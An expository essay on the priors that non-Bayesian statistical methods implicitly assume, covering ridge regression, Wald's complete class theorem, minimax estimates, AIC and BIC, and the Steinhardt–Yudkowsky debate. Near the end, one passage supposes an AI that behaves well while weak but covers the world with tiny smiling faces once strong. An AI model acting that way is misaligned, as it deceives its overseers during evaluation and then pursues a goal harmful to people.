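# Explaining why statistical methods work by the prior they implicitly assume

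## What it means to find the prior behind a method

An implicit prior is a probability distribution that, together with suitable assumptions about the data and how serious different errors are, reproduces the output of a method whose inventors never mentioned a prior. In Bayesian inference, the analyst states a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, before using the data, and then updates it on the data with Bayes' theorem. Many textbook methods were instead invented to solve a specific problem, such as finding the straight line closest to a cloud of points or repairing a calculation that kept giving absurd numbers. Someone else later noticed that a Bayesian with a particular prior would have reported the same result.

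Statisticians disagree about what it means when a method gives the same answer as a Bayesian analysis with a particular prior. Some, including some Bayesians, treat the agreement as a coincidence. Others think it is the reason the method works, and that when the method fails, the prior is at fault. They disagree partly because people use much the same words for claims of very different strength. The differences are easier to see once you know how the agreement arises.

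### One faulty part

A machine is either in order, in which case 10% of its parts are faulty, or worn, in which case 60% are. From experience, the foreman puts the probability that it is worn at 20%, which is the prior. An inspector checks one part and finds it faulty. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown, here 0.1 if the machine is in order and 0.6 if it is worn. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, giving 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a machine in order and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a worn one, then rescales the two products to add up to one. The result is the posterior, which is 40% for a machine in order and 60% for a worn one.

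Suppose the foreman must now report a single figure for the fault rate. To choose it, he needs a loss function as well as the posterior. A loss function specifies how bad each size of error is. If the loss is the square of the error, the best report is the posterior mean, 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40, even though the machine cannot have that rate. If all errors are equally bad, whatever their size, the best report is the posterior mode, 0.60, also known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Statisticians call the procedure with the smallest expected loss the Bayes rule for that prior and loss, so the same prior gives a different Bayes rule for each of these losses.

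The prior must also be coherent, meaning that it is a single distribution that the analyst fixes beforehand and does not change to suit the data or the sample size. If the foreman, alarmed by the faulty part, raised his prior from 20% to 60% and then applied Bayes' theorem to that same part, he would get 90%, because he would have counted the part twice. Coherence also requires probabilities to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives 60% to "worn" and 60% to "in order" will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the machine is worn, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is in order. Exactly one ticket pays, so they lose 20 cents whether or not the machine is worn. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

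A second inspector uses no prior. She names whichever state gives the observed part the higher probability, so she says "worn" after a faulty part and "in order" after a sound one. This is the method of maximum likelihood. Under all-or-nothing loss, a Bayesian reaches the same two verdicts with any prior probability of wear between 1/7 and 9/13, or about 14% to 69%. Under squared error, no prior reproduces her answers. The Bayesian's estimate is then a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.6, which equals 0.6 only for someone certain of wear, and that person would never answer 0.1 after a sound part. So it makes little sense to ask for "the" prior behind a method without specifying the likelihood and the loss, and the answer can be a wide range of priors or none.

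### Least squares and ridge regression

Most people first meet an implicit prior in regression. In the simplest case, an outcome y equals a coefficient β times a predictor x, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Suppose there are two observations, y = 3.5 at x = 1 and y = 5.5 at x = 3. The sum of the squared x values, written x'x, is 1 + 9 = 10, and the sum of the products of x and y, written x'y, is 3.5 + 16.5 = 20. Least squares picks the β that minimizes the sum of squared errors, Σ(y − βx)². That β is x'y / x'x = 2.

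If the noise is Gaussian, the log-likelihood is −Σ(y − βx)² / 2σ² plus a constant, and adding the log prior gives the log posterior, up to a constant. A flat prior gives every value of β the same weight, so it adds only another constant, and the posterior peaks where the sum of squares is smallest. The least squares estimate is therefore the posterior mode under Gaussian noise and a flat prior. This prior is improper, meaning it is not a true probability distribution, because a constant weight over the whole number line cannot integrate to one. It is also a strange belief, since it makes a coefficient of a million no more surprising beforehand than a coefficient of 2.

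Replace the flat prior with a normal one, centred on zero with variance τ². The log posterior becomes

−Σ(y − βx)² / 2σ² − β² / 2τ²

and multiplying by −2σ² shows that its peak is the β that minimises

Σ(y − βx)² + (σ²/τ²) β².

Setting the derivative to zero gives β = x'y / (x'x + k), with k = σ²/τ². For noise variance 1 and prior variance 0.1, k is 10, and the estimate falls from 2 to 20 / (10 + 10) = 1. The least-squares estimate is 2 with variance σ²/x'x = 0.1, and the prior has mean 0 with variance 0.1. Because the two variances are equal, the new estimate is the average of 2 and 0. The posterior is normal, so its mean, median and mode coincide, and the usual loss functions all give the same estimate.

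If the penalty is added to minus the log-likelihood instead of to the sum of squares, the multiplier of β² is 1/(2τ²), which here is 5 instead of 10. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, uses the letter k for both multipliers, so anyone checking the algebra against that paper will need to note which one k stands for.

The estimate with k in it is called ridge regression. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) proposed it in *Ridge Regression* to deal with correlated predictors, without starting from a prior. In industrial data, least squares often gave such predictors coefficients that were far too large or had the wrong sign, and made no sense as physics or chemistry. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.99, the data determine the sum of their coefficients well but their difference hardly at all. The average squared distance between the least-squares estimates and the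 true coefficients is then about 100σ², against 2σ² for uncorrelated predictors. Adding a small k to the formula makes the estimates more stable. With k = 0.1, ridge regression multiplies the estimated sum by 0.95 and the estimated difference by 0.09.

A Bayesian would want this pattern, in which the estimate follows the data where they carry information and stays near the prior mean of zero where they carry almost none. Hoerl and Kennard noted in a short paragraph that each ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior with variance σ²/k, and added that readers who disliked the Bayesian view could think of the same formula as constrained estimation.

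### From an identity to a universal claim

The search for such identities goes back at least to John Pratt's 1965 paper on the Bayesian interpretation of standard inference statements, from which Stephens takes the image of a "Bayesian lamp" that lights up non-Bayesian methods. In *Decisions as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's Confidence Concept* (1977), Pratt wrote that some standard methods relate to Bayesian decision theory only through "mathematical (not conceptual) identities and approximations". Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, was harsher and thought that many frequentist devices could have at best "accidental and approximate" success. Kadane (2020) still called agreement of this kind "a coincidence that holds only in special cases". All three were committed Bayesians. They did not take the agreement as support for frequentism, and they thought that when the answers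 diverged, one had to decide which theory was fundamental.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the agreement more weight. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) relied on Richard Cox's theorems, according to which any system that represents plausibility by numbers and meets certain consistency conditions must follow the rules of probability. A system that breaks those rules will contradict itself somewhere. Jaynes's example was a computer program that offered its users seven different rules for combining the "confidence factors" of two propositions. On this view, probability theory is the only consistent way to reason from incomplete information, so a method that gives good answers must approximate it.

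Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, made the strongest version of this claim in *Beautiful Probability* (2008). He conceded that the exact Bayesian calculation often cannot be carried out, but held that any substitute does well insofar as it comes close to that calculation and badly insofar as it strays from it. His examples are the two identities above, that linear regression gives the best point estimate under a uniform prior and that regularized regression gives the best point estimate under a Gaussian prior.

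These writers are not all defending one thing. Three claims are in play, and they need separate names.

- **The existence claim**: some methods not designed by Bayesian reasoning have a Bayesian reading. This is a matter of algebra, case by case, and nobody disputes it. Kadane and Savage accept it as readily as Yudkowsky does.
- **The usefulness claim**: knowing the reading helps people use the method. This is Stephens's position. He calls the search for a prior, and where necessary a loss function, looking through the "Bayesian lens", and hopes to learn from it what a procedure takes for granted, when it should do well and when to avoid it.
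- **The universal claim**: every method that works does so because it approximates the Bayesian calculation.

Stephens does not hold the universal claim, and half of that paper is a warning against "Bayesian blinkers". One example concerns genetic studies in which some genotypes are missing. The principled Bayesian procedure draws many plausible completions of the data and averages the results over them. A common shortcut fills each gap with its average value and treats that value as observed data. Stephens and a colleague found that the shortcut could give more reliable results even when the principled version used a large number of draws, because random sampling adds noise. A defender of the universal claim can reply that both procedures were approximations and the shortcut was closer to the exact answer. That may well be right, but no one could tell beforehand from the principle which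 approximation would be closer.

One of the two main arguments for the universal claim is coherence. Yudkowsky argues from Cox's theorems and Dutch books that any method that isn't Bayesian must fail some test of consistency. But a method that fails such a test can still be accurate on the problems one actually meets. Passing doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the prior may be terrible, so the foreman could be perfectly coherent and still quite wrong about his machine.

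The other argument is physical. In Yudkowsky's *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), a mind begins with no information about some part of the world and ends with ten bits of it. Unless it created information from nothing, against the second law of thermodynamics, it must have encountered evidence and processed some of it in the right direction. So any process that contributes to finding the truth must have "at least a little Bayesian structure". The premises seem sound, but they show only that a successful method must respond to evidence, not that it approximates a posterior under some prior one could write down. A thermometer also gains information about the temperature of a room, and no one has to find its prior to explain how. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, warning that someone who knows a process is Bayesian, without knowing how, holds "nothing but a password".

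*Beautiful Probability* says that no method can beat the exact Bayesian calculation unless it uses knowledge left out of that calculation, "perhaps in the form of disguised prior information". This is a theorem for a fixed prior and loss. But it is a weak explanation of why real methods succeed, because one can always say afterwards that a winning method had a better prior hidden inside it. The explanation can be tested only when somebody produces the hidden prior or shows that none exists.

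People disagree partly about what it means for a method to work. Jaynes imagined two medical researchers who both end with 70 cures among 100 patients. One had planned to stop at 100 patients, while the other had planned to continue until the cure rate was clearly above 60%. The likelihood of a cure rate θ is proportional to θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰ in both cases, so a Bayesian draws the same conclusion from both. Standard tests do not, because the two plans could have produced different data. Jaynes and Yudkowsky find this absurd, but a firm that runs thousands of experiments may disagree. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) examines online comparisons of two versions of a product. With a flat prior and a sample size fixed in advance, the Bayesian test is numerically identical to the ordinary z-test. If the analyst instead keeps checking the data and stops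 as soon as the posterior probability that the new version is better passes 95%, the rate of false alarms rises, just as it does with repeated checks of a z-test. The posterior remains coherent, but it lacks a frequentist guarantee, a statement about long-run performance that holds for every value of the unknowns without a prior. Whether the test has failed therefore depends on whether the analyst needed that guarantee.

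### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky answers people who treat statistics as a box of tools by comparing Bayes' theorem to the limit on heat engines. No real engine running between a hot and a cold reservoir can be more efficient than an ideal one, called a Carnot engine. With reservoirs at 500 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 1 − 300/500, or 40%. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but the limit still applies to the car's engine. An engineer whose motor reaches 25% knows how much room is left and can look for the losses. On this view, Bayes' theorem is a law in the same sense, because it limits every method, including those that don't use it.

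In the regression example, if the coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.1, no estimator can have an average squared error below 0.05. The ridge estimate with k = 10 reaches this minimum, while least squares has twice that error, 0.1.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) separates the law from any advice to follow it directly. Every solvable maze has a shortest path, but a walker with a poor memory and no map may still do best to keep one hand on the left wall. He should not abandon that rule for a single tempting turn, since switching to another wall can leave him circling forever. The essay also fairly presents the other side's complaint that people who talk about ideals come to mistake their current recipe for the ideal, or assume that the returns on mortgage securities are Gaussian because the mathematics is neater.

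I think the analogy is useful, but it fails in one way that matters here. An engineer can measure the temperatures of the two reservoirs, whereas the ceiling of 0.05 depends on an assumed prior variance of 0.1. If the true variance is different, so is the ceiling. The law determines what is best given a prior, but not where the prior should come from.

### Four questions for an implicit prior

Many methods have a Bayesian interpretation if we can choose the prior, likelihood and loss freely. Four questions help distinguish interpretations that explain something about a method from those that only redescribe it.

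Finding the prior behind a method means finding a prior, likelihood and loss that reproduce the method, and establishing how exactly they do so. For ridge regression the match is exact on every data set, and it holds for the posterior mean as well as the mode. Some other matches are only approximate, some need a prior that changes with the data and so is not coherent, and some hold only for the mode. The standard example of this last kind is the lasso, which is related to ridge regression but uses a different penalty. Stephens regards such matches as weak, because the mode is the best estimate only under all-or-nothing loss, which is an odd choice for a continuous quantity.

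The prior in the worked example fits the world poorly. Under a prior variance of 0.1, the least-squares estimate should fall around zero with variance 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.45. The observed value of 2 is about four and a half standard deviations from zero. Anyone who had stated this prior openly would now doubt it, but someone who had only set k to 10 might not notice the problem.

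*Does the reading predict a failure or an improvement that people did not already know about?* For ridge regression, Stephens points out that it suggests a way to choose k, which is to pick the prior variance that makes the observed data most probable. Estimating a prior from the same data it is then applied to is called empirical Bayes. In the example, this gives a prior variance of 3.9 and moves the estimate from 1 back up to 1.95. One coefficient gives little evidence about a prior, but with hundreds of them the procedure is worth taking seriously. The reading also changed attitudes. Marquardt (1982), who had worked on the same problems at DuPont, concluded that good data modelling must involve "the explicit imposition of prior information", either in the design of the experiment or in the analysis.

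Ridge regression has a strong rival explanation that uses no prior, and its inventors, Hoerl and Kennard, put it first. They proved that some penalty k above zero gives a smaller mean squared error than least squares, whatever the true coefficients are. This works because a little shrinkage reduces the variance of the estimate by more than it adds in squared bias.

The theorem does not give the value of k, though, and the choice matters. In the example, the average squared error over repeated data, for a fixed β, is (10 + k²β²) / (10 + k)². Least squares, with k = 0, has an error of 0.1 for every β. Ridge regression with k = 10 has an error of 0.025 + 0.25β², which is lower than 0.1 if β is within about 0.55 of zero but ten times higher if β is 2. When β is 2, the best k is 0.25, and it improves on least squares by only about 2%. In general the best k is σ²/β², which depends on the unknown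 coefficient. The Bayesian k is σ²/τ², which replaces the unknown β² with the prior variance τ². Hoerl and Kennard made the same point without Bayesian vocabulary, writing that a biased estimator "implies some prior bound on the regression vector".

So bias and variance explain why shrinking can help at all, and the prior explains how far to shrink. Bayarri and Berger (2003) thought Bayesian and frequentist statistics were related in this way quite generally, with each essential to the full development of the other. The universal claim therefore seems too strong for ridge regression, the example its defenders usually give first, but the usefulness claim seems about right.

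## The theorems that promise a prior for every good method

Consistency and thermodynamics only weakly support the universal claim, because neither shows that an accurate method must have a prior behind it. A theorem by Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, comes much closer to showing this. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), he proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not a Bayes rule for some prior, there is a Bayes rule whose risk is at least as low at every value of the unknown quantity.

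A procedure's risk is its average loss over repeated data, for one fixed value of the unknown, and computing it requires no prior. So Wald's result uses the frequentists' own measure of performance. Someone who cares only about long-run error loses nothing by restricting the search to Bayes rules.

### The finite case

The proof is short when the unknown can take only a few values. The machine from the last section makes 10% faulty parts if it is in order and 60% if it is worn. An inspector looks at one part and says which state the machine is in. Her loss is 1 if she is wrong and 0 if she is right. Without randomizing, she has four possible rules, and each has two risks, one for each state.

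| Rule | Risk if in order | Risk if worn |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "in order" | 0 | 1 |
| Always say "worn" | 1 | 0 |
| Say "worn" only after a faulty part | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Say "worn" only after a sound part | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each rule can be plotted as a point, with its risk if in order on the horizontal axis and its risk if worn on the vertical axis. The inspector may also toss a coin to choose between two rules. Her risk in each state is then a weighted average of the two rules' risks, so her point lies on the straight line between theirs. The achievable points fill a parallelogram with the four rules at its corners. The parallelogram is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

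A method is admissible when no other has risk at least as low everywhere and lower somewhere. Any rule better than (0.1, 0.4) would have to lie in the quadrant below and to the left of that point, including the quadrant's edges. The parallelogram has no other point there, so following the part is admissible. Doing the opposite, at (0.9, 0.6), is inadmissible because both of its risks are higher.

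The quadrant is convex too, and it meets the parallelogram only at the corner. Two convex sets that touch but do not overlap always have a straight line between them (a plane, if there are three states). Here the line passes through (0.1, 0.4) and has the equation

a × (risk if in order) + b × (risk if worn) = c.

Neither a nor b can be negative, because the line would then slope upwards and cut into the quadrant, which extends forever to the left and downwards. Rescaled to add up to one, they form a prior over the two states, and the left side of the equation is the expected loss under that prior. Every achievable point lies on the line or on its far side, so no rule has a lower expected loss than following the part. The admissible rule is therefore a Bayes rule for that prior.

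Several lines fit through that corner. The steepest runs along the edge to (0, 1) and gives a prior probability of wear of 1/7. The flattest runs along the edge to (1, 0) and gives 9/13. These are the limits that Bayes' theorem gave for the same rule in the last section.

Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state some probability. A rule that did better in one state and no worse in the others would have a lower expected loss under that prior, but the Bayes rule already has the lowest possible.

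This proof depends on allowing randomized choices. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) gives the example of a safe action worth 2 in each of two possible worlds and two gambles, one worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, the other worth 10 and 1. Neither gamble beats the safe action in both worlds, yet no prior makes the safe action best. A coin toss between the gambles does beat it in both, since the toss is worth 5.5 on average in either world.

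Demski also points out that nothing in the proof requires the weights to be beliefs. If we replace the states with people and the risks with how badly each person fares, the same line gives each person's weight in a compromise that can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off. John Harsanyi's well-known argument for utilitarianism rests on a very similar theorem. Those weights are not degrees of belief, so a line through the corner of a risk diagram is not by itself evidence that whoever uses the rule holds the prior, even unconsciously.

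### When there are infinitely many possibilities

Most unknowns in statistics can take any value on a line, and for these an admissible method need not be the Bayes rule for any prior. Suppose a measurement x is normally distributed around an unknown θ with variance 1, and we estimate θ by x. Under squared error the risk is 1 whatever θ is. This estimate is admissible, but it is not the Bayes rule for any prior. A normal prior centred on zero with variance k² gives the estimate x × k²/(k² + 1), which is 0.990x for k = 10 and 0.9999x for k = 100. The multiplier approaches 1 as k grows, but no finite k makes it exactly 1.

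Statisticians have two standard repairs. They count limits of Bayes rules as Bayes rules, and they allow improper priors, such as the flat prior, which here gives x exactly. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) traces the long series of theorems that show when these repairs suffice, all of which need regularity conditions on the model and the loss. Even so, being a limit of Bayes rules does not guarantee that a method is admissible.

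Improper priors also lead to paradoxes. Suppose two strangers each pick a positive whole number, and your prior for each pick is flat over all such numbers. If you learn that the first number is, say, 5,000, you become certain that the second is larger, because only 5,000 of the infinitely many possibilities are not. If you learn the second number instead, you become certain that the first is larger. You therefore know in advance that you will be certain the number you haven't seen is larger, whichever one you learn, and the two conclusions contradict each other. This kind of problem is called nonconglomerability.

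Duanmu and Roy keep the prior a true probability distribution but extend the number line. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that infinite numbers and infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number, can be added to the number line without contradiction. A normal prior can then have an infinite standard deviation K. Its total probability is still one, and it is flat to within an infinitesimal over all the ordinary numbers. The Bayes estimate differs from x by an infinitesimal. The expected loss of x is 1 and the minimum is K²/(K² + 1), so x exceeds the minimum by about 1/K², which is infinitesimal.

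This leads to a proof that x is admissible. Suppose a rival estimate were nowhere worse than x, and better by some ordinary amount when θ is near 3. The prior gives that neighbourhood a probability of the order of 1/K, so the rival's expected loss would be lower than that of x by an amount of the order of 1/K. But under this prior no estimate can improve on x by more than about 1/K², which is infinitely smaller, so no such rival exists. With three unknown means at once, the neighbourhood's probability shrinks to the order of 1/K³ and the proof fails. It has to fail, because the usual estimate is inadmissible in that case.

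Duanmu and Roy's general theorem covers every procedure with finite risk. For some prior of this kind, such a procedure comes within an infinitesimal of the best expected loss if and only if no rival beats it by a fixed margin at every parameter value. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, then characterized admissibility itself. Informally, a procedure is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for a prior that gives every possible parameter value at least an infinitesimal probability. They object to calling this a weakened notion of prior, since the new priors obey all the usual rules in the larger number system.

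The mathematics seems right, and it takes the claim that a prior exists about as far as anyone could ask. But such a prior can be a very poor description of what somebody believes. The prior behind the estimate x gives an infinitesimal probability to θ lying between minus a trillion and a trillion, and people who weigh a letter and write down the reading don't believe that about the letter's weight.

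### A different prior for every sample size

Sometimes a method has a perfectly ordinary prior and the trouble is that it has too many of them. Suppose n people answer a yes-or-no question and X of them say yes. The obvious estimate of the true share p is X/n, whose average squared error is p(1 − p)/n. This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/(4n). A minimax estimate has the smallest possible worst-case risk, and for this problem it is

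(X + √n/2) / (n + √n),

which amounts to adding √n imaginary people, half of whom say yes.

Its variance is np(1 − p)/(n + √n)² and its squared bias is n(1/2 − p)²/(n + √n)². These add up to a risk of 1/(4(√n + 1)²) for every p, because p(1 − p) + (1/2 − p)² is always 1/4.

The prior belongs to the Beta family on the interval from 0 to 1. Beta(a, a) is symmetric around 1/2 and gets narrower as a increases. Under that prior the posterior mean is (X + a)/(n + 2a), so the minimax estimate is the Bayes rule for a = √n/2. This also proves that the estimate is minimax. Its risk is the same at every p, so another estimate with a smaller worst-case risk would have a smaller risk at every p, and therefore a smaller expected loss under the Beta prior. That is impossible, because the Bayes rule minimizes expected loss under its prior.

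With 100 respondents the prior is Beta(5, 5), which puts 95% of its probability between about 0.21 and 0.79. With 10,000 respondents it is Beta(50, 50), and the interval narrows to about 0.40 to 0.60. Someone who held these priors would become more confident that opinion was evenly split just by deciding to ask more people, before anyone had answered. No other prior works for both surveys, because the estimates at a given n determine the variance of the prior. It has to be 1/(4(√n + 1)), which is 1/44 for the small survey and 1/404 for the large one. So the method is Bayesian at each sample size, but no single prior produces its estimates at every sample size.

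The formula narrows the prior by the same amount whatever the reason for a large sample. This may be defensible for some surveys, since people pay for 10,000 interviews when they expect a close vote, which makes the sample size itself evidence. That defense doesn't apply when the survey is large only because the client has a large budget.

Game theory better explains why the prior changes with the sample size. Imagine an opponent who chooses the distribution of p to make your estimate as bad as possible. A share near 1/2 is the hardest to estimate, but if the opponent always chose exactly 1/2, you would answer 1/2 and be right. The opponent does best by spreading p around 1/2 just widely enough that you gain nothing by guessing, and the more data you have, the less spread that takes. The opponent's best choice is Beta(√n/2, √n/2). This prior describes the worst case for the estimator, which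 need not resemble the conditions of the actual survey. With 10,000 respondents, the minimax estimate is better than X/n only if p lies between about 0.43 and 0.57, and even at 1/2 the improvement is just 2%. At p = 0.1 its risk is 2.7 times that of X/n.

### AIC and BIC

The same problem turns up in a pair of formulas that scientists use to choose between models. A model with more adjustable parameters always fits the data at least as well, so the formulas charge for parameters. If L is the highest likelihood that the model can achieve, K its number of parameters and n the sample size, then

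AIC = −2 log L + 2K and BIC = −2 log L + K log n,

and the model with the lowest score wins. Hirotugu Akaike derived AIC, his information criterion, as an estimate of how much information a fitted model loses in approximating reality, with no prior involved. Gideon Schwarz derived BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, as a large-sample approximation to the Bayesian answer. Its usual reading gives every model the same prior probability, whatever n is.

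If an extra parameter raises the log-likelihood by 2, with 100 observations, AIC falls by 2 and favours the larger model, but BIC rises by 0.6 and favours the smaller one. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, worked out which prior would make a Bayesian agree with AIC. The prior probability of a model with K parameters must be proportional to exp(½K log n − K), or (√n/e)^K, where n is the number of observations. In the example, BIC gives the larger model odds of 0.74 to 1, and the prior multiplies them by 10/e = 3.68, which gives 2.72 to 1, the same odds as AIC.

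That prior favours complicated models, and more strongly as the sample grows. Each additional parameter multiplies a model's prior probability by 3.68 at n = 100 and by 36.8 at n = 10,000. Among twelve models with one to twelve parameters, the largest would have a prior probability of 73% in the small sample and 97% in the large one. *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006), a paper addressed to ecologists, criticized AIC on these grounds, finding that in some cases the implied prior gives almost no weight to any but the most heavily parameterized models.

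Burnham and Anderson defend the prior as "savvy" and argue that equal probabilities are the naive choice. They think real effects taper off, with a few large ones and many small ones, and that a bigger sample makes it possible to estimate more of the small ones. A sensible analyst would therefore expect to need a larger model for a larger sample.

This defence works only if the probabilities refer to something that changes with n, such as whether model 7 is the best one to fit to a sample of this size. Burnham and Anderson interpret the weights derived from AIC in roughly this way. Whether model 7 is true doesn't depend on n, so a prior for its truth that grew with the sample would be incoherent in the same way as the shifting Beta. Burnham and Anderson's reading of AIC is therefore defensible, but its justification comes entirely from the reasoning about tapering effects and estimation error.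 The prior is added afterwards, with its formula chosen to reproduce AIC.

### How little it takes to have a prior

A method can have a fixed, coherent prior and still be bad. Suppose a pollster reports 30% for every survey and ignores the replies. If the true share is 30%, he makes no error, and any other rule would be wrong at least some of the time in that case. No other rule dominates his, so it is admissible. As the theorem requires, it has a prior, which is complete certainty that the true share is 30%. Conversely, an inadmissible estimator can still perform well.

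The prior is also not unique. Expected loss multiplies the prior by the loss, so a factor can move from one to the other without changing any decision. Under squared error, the plain estimate X/n of a share p corresponds to a prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is improper and concentrates near 0 and 1. If the squared error is divided by p(1 − p), so that a given error matters more when the share is close to 0 or 1, the same estimate is the Bayes rule for a flat prior. A pollster who reports X/n is therefore assuming either that every share is equally plausible or that people almost always agree with one another, depending on a loss that the pollster has probably never specified.

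The change of loss also removes the sample-size problem. Under the rescaled loss, X/n has the same risk, 1/n, at every p. It is therefore minimax, and it is the Bayes estimator under the flat prior for every n. Changing only the loss replaced the incoherent priors that the minimax principle had led to with a single coherent one.

Some critics object to starting from a loss at all. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) objects that the complete class theorem assumes agents have a utility function, which is much of what a foundation for rational choice should establish. Demski had earlier tried to answer this objection by starting with only a ranking of outcomes in each possible world, treating the coin tosses as part of the world, and constructing utilities from those rankings. The argument is a sketch and still assumes a settled ranking in each world.

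### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Yudkowsky argued publicly about how much these results support the universal claim. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (Steinhardt, 2014) went through the usual reasons for calling Bayesian methods optimal, and Yudkowsky replied in the comments. Steinhardt wrote that he had once been convinced that everything should have a Bayesian explanation.

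The first argument was about Dutch books. Steinhardt would rather spend effort on matching reality than on internal consistency. He imagined a trader who is about to run a program that will earn thousands of dollars when a colleague insists on first adding checks that no subset of the trades can lose money. Steinhardt thought the trader would do better to write the next program. Yudkowsky replied that a set of rules that inherently produces Dutch books cannot be the right account of reasoning, because some of its answers must be wrong even with well-calibrated prior knowledge and unlimited computing power. He was not saying that people should add such checks.

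Yudkowsky's inference is valid but doesn't establish all he needs, since the foreman in the last section could be perfectly coherent and still wrong about his machine. Demski, who defends Bayesian decision theory, also abandoned Dutch books as a foundation in favor of the complete class theorem, because Dutch books concern bets that nobody is offering, while the theorem concerns actual losses.

Steinhardt objected that that theorem doesn't help anyone choose a good decision rule. Given any rule, someone with infinite computing power could find a Bayesian rule that does at least as well, but the Bayesian rule might still do badly. In Steinhardt's phrase, the theorem shows only that "every local optimum is Bayesian". He would rather have a rule that is close to the best, even if it can be slightly improved, than an unimprovable rule that is far from the best. He added that frequentists offer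 methods for finding a good rule, such as minimax.

Yudkowsky admitted that the complete class theorem was the argument he understood least, but he still thought it counted against non-Bayesian rules. He would change his mind if someone showed that the Bayesian rule wins only unfairly, in the way that "Just buy the winning lottery ticket" beats every investment plan. He said Steinhardt had given no such example.

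The complaint holds up, although "local optimum" is a loose term for it. An admissible rule can fall short of a global optimum only if there is some way to weigh one value of the unknown against another. The pollster who always reports 30%, for example, has the best possible rule if the share is 30%. So Steinhardt needs a criterion as much as Yudkowsky needs a prior. Minimax is a criterion, but it leads to a Beta(50, 50) prior for the large survey, and few pollsters would be happy with that.

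They also disagreed about computation. Steinhardt posed a sparse-recovery problem that a standard non-Bayesian algorithm solves quickly but for which the exact Bayesian calculation is intractable. Yudkowsky replied that an algorithm that quickly finds a good point on a Bayesian landscape is no argument against the landscape, and that only a wrong answer from the Bayesian calculation with unlimited computing power would count. He gave nonconglomerability as an example of a serious objection with a literature behind it, but thought Jaynes had answered it by tracing the paradoxes to careless use of limits.

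Yudkowsky stated the universal claim behind these disputes when he wrote that the success of any frequentist algorithm ought to have a Bayesian explanation. Steinhardt asked why anyone should expect that. Bayesian methods have solved many problems, but so have frequentist ones, and being useful doesn't make a method a universal standard. Asked for a method without a Bayesian explanation, one commenter named FCI, an algorithm that infers a causal graph from the independences it finds in data. The commenter did not know how to write a likelihood for a model of four continuous variables about which one knows only that A is independent of B, and C of D, and believed that nobody else did. A Bayesian explanation needs a likelihood to combine with the prior. At most, the example shows that the explanation was missing in 2014, but a defender of the universal claim still has to supply one.

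### A guarantee that needs no prior

The strongest part of Steinhardt's essay is a different explanation of why some methods work. Suppose you bet on a long series of races. Before each race you see the bets of N advisers, and afterwards you see how much each lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. You know nothing about horses or the advisers. Your regret is your total loss minus the total loss of the adviser who lost the least over the whole series.

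The multiplicative-weights method starts every adviser with a weight of 1. After each race it multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive constant, so the weights of advisers who lose money shrink. For the next race you pick an adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and copy the bet. The choice is random because an opponent who could predict it could fix the races so that your adviser lost every time, even though one of two advisers with opposite bets would win at least half the races.

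The guarantee follows from tracking the total weight.

- At the start the total weight is N, and at the end it is at least e^(−η × the best adviser's loss), because the best adviser's own weight is part of it.
- In each race, the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least η times your expected loss, less a correction of at most η²/8. This is a standard inequality for losses between 0 and 1.
- Putting the two together over T races, your expected regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

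The best η is √(8 ln N / T), which gives a regret of at most √(T ln N / 2). With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, ln N is 20.7 and the bound is 322, or about 0.03 per race.

This proof assumes nothing about the races, which may be independent, correlated or rigged by somebody who knows the method. It works because it compares you only with the best adviser. If all billion advisers are bad, you will lose about as much as the best of them. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) presents a family of such methods, which predict by correcting past mistakes and have guarantees that hold whatever happens.

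The bound does depend on every loss lying between 0 and 1, and Yudkowsky challenged it with the example of an AI that aims to produce smiles. It makes people happy while it is weak, but covers the world with tiny smiling faces once it is strong, so its past good behaviour offers no protection. Steinhardt suggested letting the algorithm consult its programmers, with a small fixed loss each time, and said that without any assumptions no one can do well, Bayesians included. That is fair, but a guarantee of 0.03 per round offers little reassurance when a single round can be catastrophic.

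Bayesians have a better reply to the guarantee itself. Suppose the advisers announce probabilities, each adviser's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and η is 1. Multiplying a weight by e^(−loss) then means multiplying it by that probability, which is the likelihood. The equal starting weights are the prior, the updated weights are the posterior, and the method is Bayes' theorem.

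The guarantee also improves. If you forecast with the weighted average of the N advisers' probabilities, your total loss exceeds the best adviser's by at most ln N. With a billion advisers, that bound is about 20.7, however long the series runs.

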